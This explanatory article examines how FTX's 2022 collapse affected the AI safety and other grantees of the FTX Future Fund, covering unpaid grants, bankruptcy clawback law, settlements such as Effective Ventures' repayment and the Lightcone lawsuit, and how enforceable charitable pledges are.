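# Grant commitment structures that protect grantees when a donor's assets collapse

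## How did FTX's collapse reach the organisations it funded?

A grant commitment structure determines when a donor's promised money changes hands, who owns it until then, and what the recipient can still count on if the donor's fortune disappears. The recipient, or grantee, may be a charity, a university or a single researcher. Large grants often run for years, so grantees hire staff and sign leases in reliance on money due later, and the donor can lose everything before paying it. To reduce that risk, a funder can pay several years of a grant in advance, move wealth irrevocably to an independent entity, or put the whole promised sum into escrow or other safe assets when making the promise. A grantee can also keep its own reserve.

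The failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made protecting grantees from a donor's collapse an urgent question in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. FTX's co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give where their money does the most good, and he had committed to giving away his whole fortune. Within nine months, his newest charity had become a major funder of work on AI, pandemics and other long-run dangers, but it then abruptly stopped paying.

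### How a promised grant works

ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, had a fairly ordinary large grant from the Bankman-Fried family. Building a Stronger Future, the foundation Bankman-Fried set up with his brother Gabe, promised it $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the first instalment arrived in February 2022 and the rest was due in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica announced that it would use the gift to hire a team for the next three years: a leader, an editor, three reporters, a data reporter and a developer. It therefore took on costs at once, before it had received much of the money.

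A pledge is a donor's promise to give later, and it may or may not be legally binding. A grant agreement is a document in which the funder and grantee set out the sum, the purpose, the payment dates and any conditions. Neither transfers any money, so until an instalment arrives, the grantee depends on what the donor still owns on the day it falls due.

Many donors give through a separate legal entity. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family, and US law requires it to pay out a minimum each year. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The charity legally owns the money, and the donor only recommends where it should go. Either can hold large sums that the donor has already given away, or almost nothing. If a foundation depends on its founder's next transfer to pay its grants, its commitments are no safer than the founder's own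 would be.

### What the Future Fund gave and promised

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, the umbrella for Bankman-Fried's giving. At launch, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to causes that included developing AI safely and preventing catastrophic pandemics (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Most of the money was to come from Bankman-Fried. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who were also senior figures in his companies, made major contributions too.

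In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, the fund's own staff (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Staff had found 25 of these themselves, worth about $73 million. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 awards, worth about $26 million. The remaining 168, worth about $31 million, came through "regranting", in which the fund gave over 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and approved most of what they recommended, typically within 72 hours.

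Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of the 262 awards and for $20 million, or about 15 per cent of the money. Some sources give a figure of $32 million for AI safety, which does not match the fund's own table for June. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of the field's funders, also gives about $20 million for February to June. The larger figure may include grants from the summer and autumn. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news summary from December 2022 that drew on New York Times reporting, put the sum earmarked for AI safety at $30 million. It also reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was spent on shares in the AI company Anthropic rather than on grants.

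Most recipients got small grants, and a few large awards made up most of the total. Forty-one awards of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million of the $132 million, while 119 awards of under $50,000 came to about $2 million. AI awards tended to be small. Sixty of the 76 came from regrantors, and those 60 totalled $11 million. The large ones included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on a language model, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's group at Cornell University to work on alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Individuals received much smaller grants, such as $42,600 to Andi Peng for salary and computing and $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research. A researcher who lives on a grant of that size has to find another job if it is lost, whereas an organisation can trim its budget.

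None of these totals measures cash paid. Press accounts often described the $132 million as spent, but the staff wrote only that they had "made" the grants, some of which may not yet have been paid. Kahn reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. Gamboa (2022), writing for the Associated Press, gave the FTX Foundation's own figure of $190 million, which covers all donations by the foundation and related non-profits, not just the Future Fund. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* gives the only figure for unpaid grants, from one unnamed person familiar with the fund, who said that about $90 million of promised grants would never reach the grantees. Subtracting that from $160 million suggests that the fund had paid out roughly $70 million. The estimate is rough because the fund could still make awards after 1 September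 and its public list included offers that recipients had turned down. If it is about right, grantees never received more than half of what the Future Fund promised.

### Who was paying

Grantees had trouble finding out which legal entity was responsible for paying their grants. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The FTX Foundation is a philanthropic collective* (2022) preserves the foundation's description of itself as a "philanthropic collective", which named a separate non-profit, FTX Philanthropy Inc., as the body that took gifts from FTX's users and employees. When an applicant asked under the launch post which entity would pay, Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, answered that it depended on the circumstances. The payer could be a non-profit called FTX Foundation Inc., a donor-advised fund belonging to one of the board members, or another entity if the fund was investing in a company.

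University offices, which have to record a legal sponsor for every grant, pressed for details of the foundation's legal status. The University of California, Irvine wrote under the same post that it had been unable to confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity. Someone at UC Santa Cruz asked twice for the details that the university's database required. Another applicant asked whether it was a private foundation or a public charity, because different rules apply to the two. The answers would have shown whether the promised money had already left Bankman-Fried's control.

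Some grants were paid directly by companies in the FTX group. 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, received $25,000 from the Future Fund in May 2022. Its spokesperson Jake Eberts told Bloomberg News that the wire came from North Dimension Inc., one of the more than 130 companies that later went into bankruptcy together. In their second report, the executives who took over FTX after its collapse traced a $300,000 grant for a book and a $400,000 grant for animated videos to a North Dimension bank account that held customers' deposits. They also found that the FTX Foundation's other grant money had come from accounts that mixed customers' funds with company funds.

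An endowment, meaning invested capital that a charity owns and uses to fund its work, would have reduced this dependence. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) noted that the Future Fund never disclosed one. The fund's launch post gives a spending target and lists donors but does not mention capital already in hand. The June update mentions more than $100 million "set aside" for regrantors, but this appears to be a budget allocation. Regrantors had used $31 million of it by mid-June, and there is no sign that the rest was held in a separate account. The donors and their companies probably supplied cash as grants fell due, which would have left every unpaid promise exposed to FTX's fortunes.

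### November 2022

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in FTT, a token created by FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from the exchange, but FTX no longer had it. By the end of the following week Bankman-Fried's personal fortune had shrunk by nearly 94 per cent, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). Bloomberg had estimated his fortune at $26 billion at its peak.

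The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, so grantees with a payment outstanding had nobody to invoice. Reuters and Kahn date the resignation to Friday the 11th, but Reynolds's account, published early that morning, gives Thursday. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, signed a public letter. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that they doubted the legitimacy of the businesses behind the foundation. They thought it likely that the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants", and offered to answer questions by e-mail in a personal capacity.

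FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with further filings on the 14th, according to a later court complaint (FTX Debtors, 2023). They filed under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company's managers reorganise or sell it under court supervision. The companies' property then became a bankruptcy estate, which the managers had to preserve for creditors. The largest group of creditors was customers who wanted their deposits back. FTX's representatives declined to tell Reuters whether the FTX Foundation was part of the proceedings. Its status made little practical difference to grantees awaiting payment, because the companies that had supplied its money were in bankruptcy.

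### Three ways to lose a grant

Grantees most commonly lost unpaid instalments, or grants that the fund had approved but not begun to pay. Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant to cover fees of about $33,600 a year and an annual stipend of £18,000. The money had not come by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He told Reuters that he found none, asked for his place to be put on hold and left on 1 February. ProPublica was less badly affected, mainly because it had other funds to draw on. Building a Stronger Future put ProPublica's 2023 and 2024 instalments on hold while reviewing its own finances, and ProPublica's leaders told staff that they would continue the work with other resources.

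Grantees also risked losing money they had already received. A bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover payments the company made before it failed, which is known as clawback. Fear of clawback harmed grantees long before any court ruled. 1Day Sooner had received a further $350,000 in August 2022, but by the end of November it had decided not to touch the money, so the grant could not be used to pay staff. One American grantee told Reuters of trying to return more than $150,000 before anyone demanded it. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million. None had yet received a formal demand, and many such recipients were waiting to see if one came. The estate eventually collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to the court-appointed examiner quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*.

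Lost renewals are harder to count because nobody had promised them, but the Future Fund encouraged grantees to expect more money. In its launch post, it asked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also paid regrantors partly according to whether it later funded the projects they had seeded, so the seed grants were openly a first stage. People changed careers on that expectation. According to the fund's June update, a quick $175,000 grant let Braden Leach, a law graduate, turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity policy instead. Even when a one-year grant is paid in full, someone in that position can be left without support when it ends. Established organisations faced the same risk on a larger scale. The fund gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $13.9 million. Kahn found that the centre had already listed the loss of major donors as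 a significant risk in its filings with the British charity regulator. Its stated remedy was better systems and financial forecasting, which can help an organisation see a shortfall coming but don't replace the lost money.

Two organisations were unaffected because they had declined the money. Our World in Data, which publishes data on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after checking the offer, and the research organisation MITRE turned down $485,000 for work on bioweapons. Neither would tell Bloomberg News why. Careful vetting of donors does not seem to be enough protection, however. Ridge Barker, a lawyer at the firm Withers, argued that non-profits cannot be expected to see what the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and Sequoia Capital missed with far greater resources. This seems right, since a small research group can check who will pay it and from what account but has little chance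 of auditing an exchange.

### Emergency money from other funders

Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was the obvious funder to step in. It gives away most of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, it funded much of the same work, and it had no money in FTX. But on 10 November 2022, in a post titled *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy announced a pause of about a month on most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. He reasoned that the organisation now had many more requests to choose from, so it would have to fund a smaller share of them. It would still pay its existing commitments, make some urgent grants, and spend what was necessary to prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees.

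Readers of the post disagreed about how far a rescue should go. One urged Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the following year. Another replied that FTX's backing did not prove that a project was worthwhile, and that weak projects should get perhaps three months' money to wind down. A third pointed out that the Future Fund's staff had already assessed these projects, and suggested asking them which grants they were keenest on. A funder who automatically replaces a failed donor's promises relies on that donor's judgement, but reassessing every project leaves grantees waiting for money they need to pay rent.

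Open Philanthropy chose to assess each case afresh, but quickly. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it invited applications within its existing focus areas, using a short form. One applicant reported being told to write nothing new and to attach only material already sent to the Future Fund. Grantees could apply if they had never received some or all of their money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. Funding was not guaranteed. Applications had to meet Open Philanthropy's usual cost-effectiveness bar, which was rising, although reviewers would give some weight to stability and continuity. Open Philanthropy planned to handle urgent and clearly strong cases first and aimed to answer the others within about six weeks. When a reader asked whether it might insure grantees against clawback, staff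 replied that they did not expect to, but that anyone worried should still apply.

The only total on record for the programme is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy recommended to support the career transition plans of individual Future Fund grantees. Open Philanthropy recorded its emergency grants to organisations separately, so comparing this sum with the $90 million in broken promises would understate the help. It classed the career money under its work to build the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks. In its post, Open Philanthropy also asked to hear from people who might give more than $250,000. Stern, a staff member, wrote elsewhere that anyone with six figures or more to give could either add to the pool or ask to see suitable applications, with the applicants' consent.

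### An honest fall and a fraud

Open Philanthropy also had less money that autumn. Karnofsky wrote that its available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had dropped. Meta's shareholders had less to give, but they still rightfully owned what was left, and no defrauded customers had a claim on their past donations. Moskovitz and Tuna had also already placed some of the money in foundations, separate from their personal fortunes. Published estimates of their net worth left this money out.

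FTX's trouble began in a similar way, with doubts about the price of a token. A sound exchange might have survived them, but FTX could not because it had been using its customers' deposits as its own. Its new management found that the exchange owed customers about $8.7 billion and had mixed their deposits with company money from the start, according to The Block's *FTX.com exchange owed customers $8.7 billion, debtors say*. Bankman-Fried denied wrongdoing, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Part of what the Future Fund gave away had therefore never belonged to its donors, so people who had lost their savings could look to grantees for repayment.

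Fraud and market losses affect a donor's grantees differently. Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments but became choosier about new ones, so its grantees mainly had to worry about renewals. FTX's grantees faced unpaid instalments, the threat of clawback and the end of renewals in the same fortnight. An honest donor may also leave instalments unpaid if it has borrowed heavily or promised more than its fallen portfolio can cover. But market losses usually leave time to adjust. Meta's shares had been sliding for a year, while FTX's first bankruptcy filings came only nine days after CoinDesk's article.

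In November 2022, Karnofsky gave both FTX's failure and the general fall in markets as reasons for raising Open Philanthropy's bar for grants. The higher bar applied to every applicant in the affected fields, so even an AI safety group that had never received money from Bankman-Fried could have its next grant reduced, delayed or refused.

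## When can a grant that has already been paid be taken back?

To protect creditors, US law lets a bankruptcy estate take back some payments the debtor made before bankruptcy. Without this power, a debtor could pay off a friend or give everything away the week before filing, and everyone else it owed would bear the loss. The rules cover gifts as well as business payments, so a charity may have to return a grant even if it didn't know its donor was in trouble, and even if it has already spent the money.

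The Bankruptcy Code gives these powers to a trustee, who takes charge of the estate. Chapter 11 cases usually have no trustee, so the company's managers use the powers instead, as FTX's new managers did. Whoever uses them must first persuade a court to cancel, or "avoid", a payment, and then collect the money from someone who received it.

### Cancelling a payment

Section 547 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2024) covers preferences, which are payments that give one creditor more than its share. A bankruptcy estate can undo a payment if the debtor made it to a creditor for an existing debt, while insolvent, in the 90 days before filing. The payment must also have given the creditor more than it would have received in a liquidation. Insolvency broadly means having debts greater than one's assets, and the law presumes it during those 90 days. For insiders, such as a company's directors,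 the period is a year.

An outright gift pays no debt, so it cannot be a preference, but an instalment of a legally binding pledge can. FTX first filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, so preferences paid since 13 August could be recovered. A grantee could try to defend an instalment as an ordinary payment of an ordinary debt. That would be easier if the donor had paid on the date in the grant agreement than if it had rushed to pay early. The Code also exempts payments below a threshold, which was $7,575 when FTX filed.

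Section 548 poses a greater risk to grantees. It covers fraudulent transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing. The rule dates back to an English statute of 1570, and the U.S. Code now divides it into actual and constructive fraud. Actual fraud means that the debtor made the payment intending to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. If the debtor did this through a trust it could benefit from, the period is ten years.

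Constructive fraud requires no bad intent. The estate has to show that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for the payment, and that its finances were weak in one of several ways. The debtor may have been insolvent or become insolvent because of the payment, had too little capital left for its business, or expected to run up debts that it could not pay when they fell due. A gift brings the donor little or nothing in return, so a constructive fraud claim against a charity usually depends on the donor's finances when it gave.

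Suppose a company with assets of $90 million and debts of $100 million gives a charity $1 million and files for bankruptcy a year later. The estate can demand the $1 million because the company was insolvent and got nothing in return. If the company's assets had been worth $150 million on the day of the gift and it lost most of them in a market crash a month later, the claim would probably fail, because a court would look at the company's finances on the date of the gift. But the court might also ask whether the company had been operating with too little capital.

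Section 544 also lets the estate cancel a gift under state law if an actual unsecured creditor of the debtor could have done so. State rules on fraudulent transfers resemble section 548, but many of them reach back four years, so a gift that is too old for the federal rule may still be at risk.

### Collecting the money

Once a court has cancelled a payment, section 550 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code allows the estate to recover the property itself or, if the court so orders, its value. The estate can collect from the first recipient or from anyone who received the property later, but only once in total. A later recipient can keep the property if it gave value, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment was open to challenge. Anyone who then receives the property in good faith from that recipient can also keep it.

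This distinction matters for charities because grantees often pass grant money on to others. A researcher employed by a grantee can normally keep their salary because they gave work in return. A small charity that received part of the grant as a gift gave nothing in return, so the estate may be able to pursue it for the money.

The estate also has a deadline for suing, separate from the limits on how old a payment may be. Section 546 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code generally allows two years from the "order for relief", which in a voluntary bankruptcy is the filing itself. The deadline can be later if a trustee is appointed during those two years, and it comes earlier if the case closes. For FTX, the two years ran out in November 2024.

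### Why good faith is not enough

A recipient sued under section 548 can keep a payment to the extent that it can show both that it gave the debtor value in exchange and that it acted in good faith. A charity that made reasonable checks on its donor can often show good faith, but it is harder to show that it gave value.

The Code defines value as property, or the payment or securing of a debt. A supplier that sold FTX $1 million of computers at a fair price could keep the money if it did not know of the fraud, because FTX received property that its creditors could sell. A research group that took $1 million and did $1 million of excellent work would have a weaker claim to keep the money. The benefit of its work went to the public, and creditors could not recover their deposits by selling the published papers.

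A binding pledge might give a grantee a better argument for keeping the money. Paying an existing debt counts as value, so the grantee could say that each instalment reduced what the donor owed. But section 548 also lets an estate cancel the promise if the donor made it within two years before the bankruptcy filing and received too little in return. The Future Fund opened less than nine months before FTX failed, so all its promises were recent enough to be challenged this way.

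### The exemption for charitable gifts

In the United States, the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 exempts certain gifts to charities from claims of constructive fraud. The donor must be a "natural person" (a human being, not a company) and must give cash or a financial instrument, such as shares, to a qualifying charity. The gift must also be no more than 15 per cent of the donor's gross income for that year, unless it is consistent with the donor's past giving.

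The same Act allowed people repaying their debts under a court-approved plan to keep donating up to 15 per cent of their gross income. Congress seems to have had in mind people who give steadily from their earnings, such as churchgoers, and the test suits them well but is less suited to someone who gives away a fortune in a few large transfers.

Even the 15 per cent test is unclear when a donor makes several gifts in a year. Lawrence Reicher points out in *Drafting Glitches* that the Act refers to a single contribution, so it is uncertain whether each gift is tested separately or all the year's gifts are tested together. A donor with an income of $1 million might give $100,000 to each of ten charities. Each gift is 10 per cent of income and would pass if tested separately, but together the gifts equal the donor's whole income and would fail. A charity could not be sure whether its gift passed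 without knowing what the donor gave to the others.

The exemption extends to claims under state law, so an estate cannot get round it by using section 544. But it does not cover actual fraud, as the American Bankruptcy Institute notes, and it does not cover gifts of land or buildings. It also does not protect a charity against a preference claim.

Recipients of money from FTX companies could expect little help from this protection, because its first condition is that the donor be a natural person, and North Dimension and Alameda were not. If Bankman-Fried had taken the money from a company and then given it in his own name, the estate could still have treated the charity as a later recipient of the company's property. The charity would then have needed to show that it gave value.

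The fraud would also have made it harder for grantees to keep the money. Courts often infer an intent to defraud when a debtor ran a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. FTX's estate would have had to connect its fraud to the particular grants, but it could have cited Bankman-Fried's conviction and the use of customer deposits to pay for some of the grants.

FTX's estate sued the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure over its grants. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that extending the exemption to gifts from companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement. A commenter there replied that this would not have helped against a claim of actual fraud, and doubted that Congress could find a sensible limit for companies. A supermarket chain may have huge revenue and a tiny profit, while a technology company may have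 the reverse, so any single percentage would be far too generous to one or useless to the other.

They also disagreed about who should bear the loss. Habryka thinks current law treats non-profits unfairly. The commenter replied that a charity at least got some work done with the money, while FTX's customers got nothing from the gift. He suggested that strong protection for large company donations might depend on a proper audit of the donor. That seems a reasonable compromise, since even a small charity can ask whether an audit exists, though it probably would not have protected FTX's grantees.

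### What FTX's estate recovered

FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. According to the court-appointed examiner, they started with the largest and worked down, and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. Non-profits returned roughly $70 million in response to this effort without being sued. But small grantees could not easily tell where the lawyers would stop, and some with grants of less than $50,000 received demand letters.

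Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and other projects, made the largest repayment whose amount is public. *EV updates* gives the total as $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission for England and Wales also recorded the British charity's share as $4,246,503, so the American charity's share was $22.54 million. If the examiner's total includes this settlement, as seems likely, Effective Ventures supplied well over a third of that total.

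Effective Ventures repaid the 2022 money in full even though a law firm it had hired found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. In a discussion that Habryka started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant who had read the court papers thought the American charity had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for that money. In return for the repayment, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. The 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed, and it would have been harder to prove that Bankman-Fried's trading firm was already insolvent when it made them.

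The American charity had passed some of its FTX money on to others. When the estate asked the court to approve the settlement, it said that suing many of these smaller recipients would cost more than it was worth, and that some might have defences of their own. Effective Ventures probably spared them from such claims by repaying the whole sum. Section 550 lets an estate collect only once, so a first grantee that repays in full also removes the claim against later recipients.

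Effective Ventures could pay the settlement because it still had some FTX money and other donors willing to help. It said the rest of the settlement came from funds whose original donors knew about and supported that use. It also assured new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. A charity without such backers would have had to cut its programmes or negotiate a smaller payment.

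The Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation, announced soon after the collapse that it would return a $1.25 million grant, saying that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, did not settle so early. In October 2023 the estate asked the court to order the group to hand over records about $6.5 million it had received between May and September 2022. Such a request is part of an investigation and does not commit the estate to suing.

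Once the November 2024 deadline had passed, most remaining recipients were probably safe under US law. A demand letter did not extend the deadline, but a recipient could have signed an agreement giving the estate more time. Grantees abroad had less certainty, since their own countries' laws may allow longer. FTX's successor trust did bring a $1.15 billion claim against Genesis Digital, a cryptocurrency mining company, in 2025, but it dropped the case in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026). Because Genesis Digital was a large business, its case gives grantees with small awards little reason to expect new claims.

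### Lightcone and the money it had spent

Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post technical work. In 2022 it was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. As Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, CFAR received and held money on its behalf. A claim over Lightcone's grants was therefore a claim against CFAR, which had other work to protect.

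According to Habryka, Lightcone received about $4 million in FTX grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. It spent the money on the two forums and shared offices in Berkeley, as FTX had intended. Lightcone had also signed renovation contracts. After paying those bills in early 2023, it ran out of money and remained in debt until about the third quarter of that year.

Lightcone could not defend itself by saying it had spent the money, because Section 550 lets an estate recover the value of a payment from its first recipient even if the money is gone. A grantee that has spent its grant must repay it out of new income, and few donors want to fund finished work. Lightcone asked its two largest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks, gave barely enough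 to cover Lightcone's existing bills.

Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka wrote that this was more than Lightcone had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX collapsed. The offer came to about 17.5 cents for each dollar of grants, and he said the estate rejected it without a counter-offer. Lightcone also had Lighthaven, a conference venue in a former Berkeley hotel, which it estimated was worth about $20 million. The mortgage was the same size, so a sale would have raised little for FTX.

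Five FTX companies sued CFAR, two Lightcone entities and the FTX Foundation on 13 May 2024, as PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows. One of the Lightcone entities was a corporation that Habryka had set up for future projects. He said it had done nothing except receive a $50 deposit. In June the two sides agreed to give CFAR and Lightcone more time to respond. The docket, last updated on 2 July 2024, shows no judgment or settlement.

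Accounts of the disputed sums differ. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024), the court filings listed a $2 million grant in March 2022 and another $2.9 million in 14 payments up to October. FTX also claimed $1 million it had put up as a deposit on the hotel, which the filings described as an unpaid loan. Habryka put the grants at about $4 million, rejected the claim for the deposit, and said that no FTX money had gone into buying the venue.

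The deposit had gone to an escrow company, a neutral third party that holds money until a sale is complete. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the escrow company was due to return the $1 million. The escrow company tried to contact North Dimension, the FTX company that had sent the money, but got no answer. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned the deposit and had tried to put the escrow company in touch with the estate. If he is right, FTX was suing Lightcone for money it could have collected from the escrow company.

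Poor communication may have made a settlement harder. The estate complained that CFAR had ignored its messages for months in 2023, and Habryka admitted leaving some unanswered. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and those he interviewed advised him to wait because the estate could use anything he told it. He later came to think that advice was something of a mistake. An early, well-documented account of its finances might have been worth the risk for a grantee with almost no money to offer, though a lawyer would have to judge what it could safely disclose.

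### Would gifts of Anthropic shares be safe?

Many Anthropic employees own shares in the company and intend to give away much of their wealth. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that charities could keep gifts of honestly earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports this as a reason to expect a different outcome from FTX's.

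For most such gifts, he appears to be right. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its estate could cancel only transfers of Anthropic's own property, which does not include shares that an employee owns outright. The donor's own bankruptcy could create a claim, but only if the gift met one of the tests in the Code. A gift meets none of them if, on the day it was made, the donor could comfortably pay all debts and was not trying to cheat anyone, even if the share price later falls.

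An honest donor may still be insolvent when making a gift. Suppose a founder borrows $60 million against $100 million in shares to buy property that becomes worthless. The share price then halves. Hoping it will recover, the founder keeps a promise to give a charity $5 million in shares, and is left with $45 million in assets and $60 million in debt. If bankruptcy follows within two years, the estate can argue that the gift was constructively fraudulent, even though nobody lied and the founder had earned the shares.

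The 1998 exemption might not protect that gift. The gift meets the first conditions, because the founder is a natural person and shares are a financial instrument. But if the founder's only income that year was a $500,000 salary, the 15 per cent limit would be $75,000, and the whole $5 million appears to be at risk under the Code, not just the part above the limit. The charity would have to show that the founder had made gifts on a similar scale before, which would be hard in the first year or two after a stock-market listing.

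A charity may be better protected against the founder's later bankruptcy if the founder sells shares and gives cash than if the founder gives the shares directly. Selling $40 million of shares that had cost almost nothing would probably add about $40 million to the founder's "gross annual income", although the Code does not define that term. The 15 per cent limit would then be about $6 million, and a $5 million cash gift in the same year would fall within it. Donors often give shares directly to avoid tax on the gain, but a direct gift adds no such income and so does not raise the limit.

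The size of the promise also matters. Some Anthropic leaders have signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, a public promise to give at least 10 per cent of income, and a gift at that level would fit within the 15 per cent exemption. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer estimated that each co-founder's pledge would be worth about $5.4 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Gifts on that scale would far exceed 15 per cent of any salary, so their safety would depend mainly on whether the donor was solvent at the time. A charity receiving a very large gift could reasonably ask about loans secured on the donor's shares and other large debts.

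Kaufman's argument also depends on the money coming from the employee, not the company. If an insolvent company donated the money itself, the charity could not use the exemption, because the donor would not be a natural person. If an insolvent company bought back its employees' shares at an inflated price, its estate might try to recover the proceeds. Section 546 protects many payments for shares that pass through banks and brokers, but not against claims of actual fraud under section 548. An employee who took part in a fraud would be in a much weaker position, and so would any charity that received the money.

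Even if the law lets a charity keep donated shares, their price can fall. A charity that receives $5 million in stock and waits for a better price could end up with $1 million. Selling promptly, if the terms of the gift and the market allow it, would protect the charity from a crash in the share price, but it would not prevent a clawback if the donor was insolvent when making the gift.

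## What is a promised grant worth when the donor cannot pay?

Most FTX grantees who lost money lost instalments they had not yet received. To collect those instalments, a grantee needed a legally enforceable promise and a donor with enough assets left to pay. Contract law mainly helps with the first requirement. It can force an unwilling donor to pay, but not a donor that has no money left.

### When a pledge binds

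In American law, a promise normally binds only if the other side gives or promises something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A gift has none, almost by definition. To enforce a signed pledge, a charity therefore has to persuade a court either that it did give something in return, or that it relied on the promise, perhaps by hiring staff, and that letting the donor withdraw would be unjust. The reliance argument is called promissory estoppel.

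In the best-known case, Mary Yates Johnston promised $5,000 to Allegheny College in Pennsylvania in June 1921, payable thirty days after her death. She wrote on the back of the pledge form that the gift should bear her name and pay for the education of future ministers. She paid $1,000 in 1923 but withdrew the promise in July 1924, and after her death the college sued her executor for the rest. In *Allegheny College v. The National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown*, Cardozo (1927) ruled for the college on behalf of New York's highest court. He reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to commemorate her when it announced the scholarship. Her promise of money and the college's implied promise of a memorial made a bargain, however small the benefit to her.

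Judge Kellogg dissented because Johnston had called the money a gift, and he saw no reason to strain to read it as a bargain. Even if she had offered a bargain, he thought, she had asked for an act rather than a promise, and the college had not performed the act when she died.

Cardozo's reasoning fits a named fellowship or building better than an ordinary research grant, where the donor asks for no memorial. Without a memorial, grantees would more often have to argue that they relied on the promise. New York's courts had already accepted such reliance as an equivalent of consideration in charity cases.

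In 1974, the Iowa Supreme Court went further and held that a company's promise to donate to a proposed new college was binding whether or not anyone had given consideration or relied on it. A fundraiser for Charles City College had asked the Northwestern Bell telephone company for a donation. According to StudyBuddy Pro's *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone*, a company manager wrote a letter promising $15,000 over three years, starting in 1968, instead of using the printed pledge card. The college's chairman, John Salsbury, personally guaranteed credit that the college obtained based on its pledges, and he sued when the company did not pay.

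The court took this rule from a draft of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential but non-binding summary of American contract law. Under section 90(2), a charitable pledge binds "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance". A New Jersey court later reached the same result, reasoning that a charity doesn't plan around any single pledge and that the real reason to enforce pledges is that society wants people to keep them.

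Few other states have accepted the rule. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, found that only Iowa and New Jersey seemed to have adopted it without qualification. Maryland's highest court declined to adopt it, and according to The Florida Bar, Florida requires actual and substantial reliance. Abely thinks the Restatement is partly to blame. Even under section 90(2), a court must find that only enforcement would avoid injustice, and the official comments reintroduce reliance as evidence of that.

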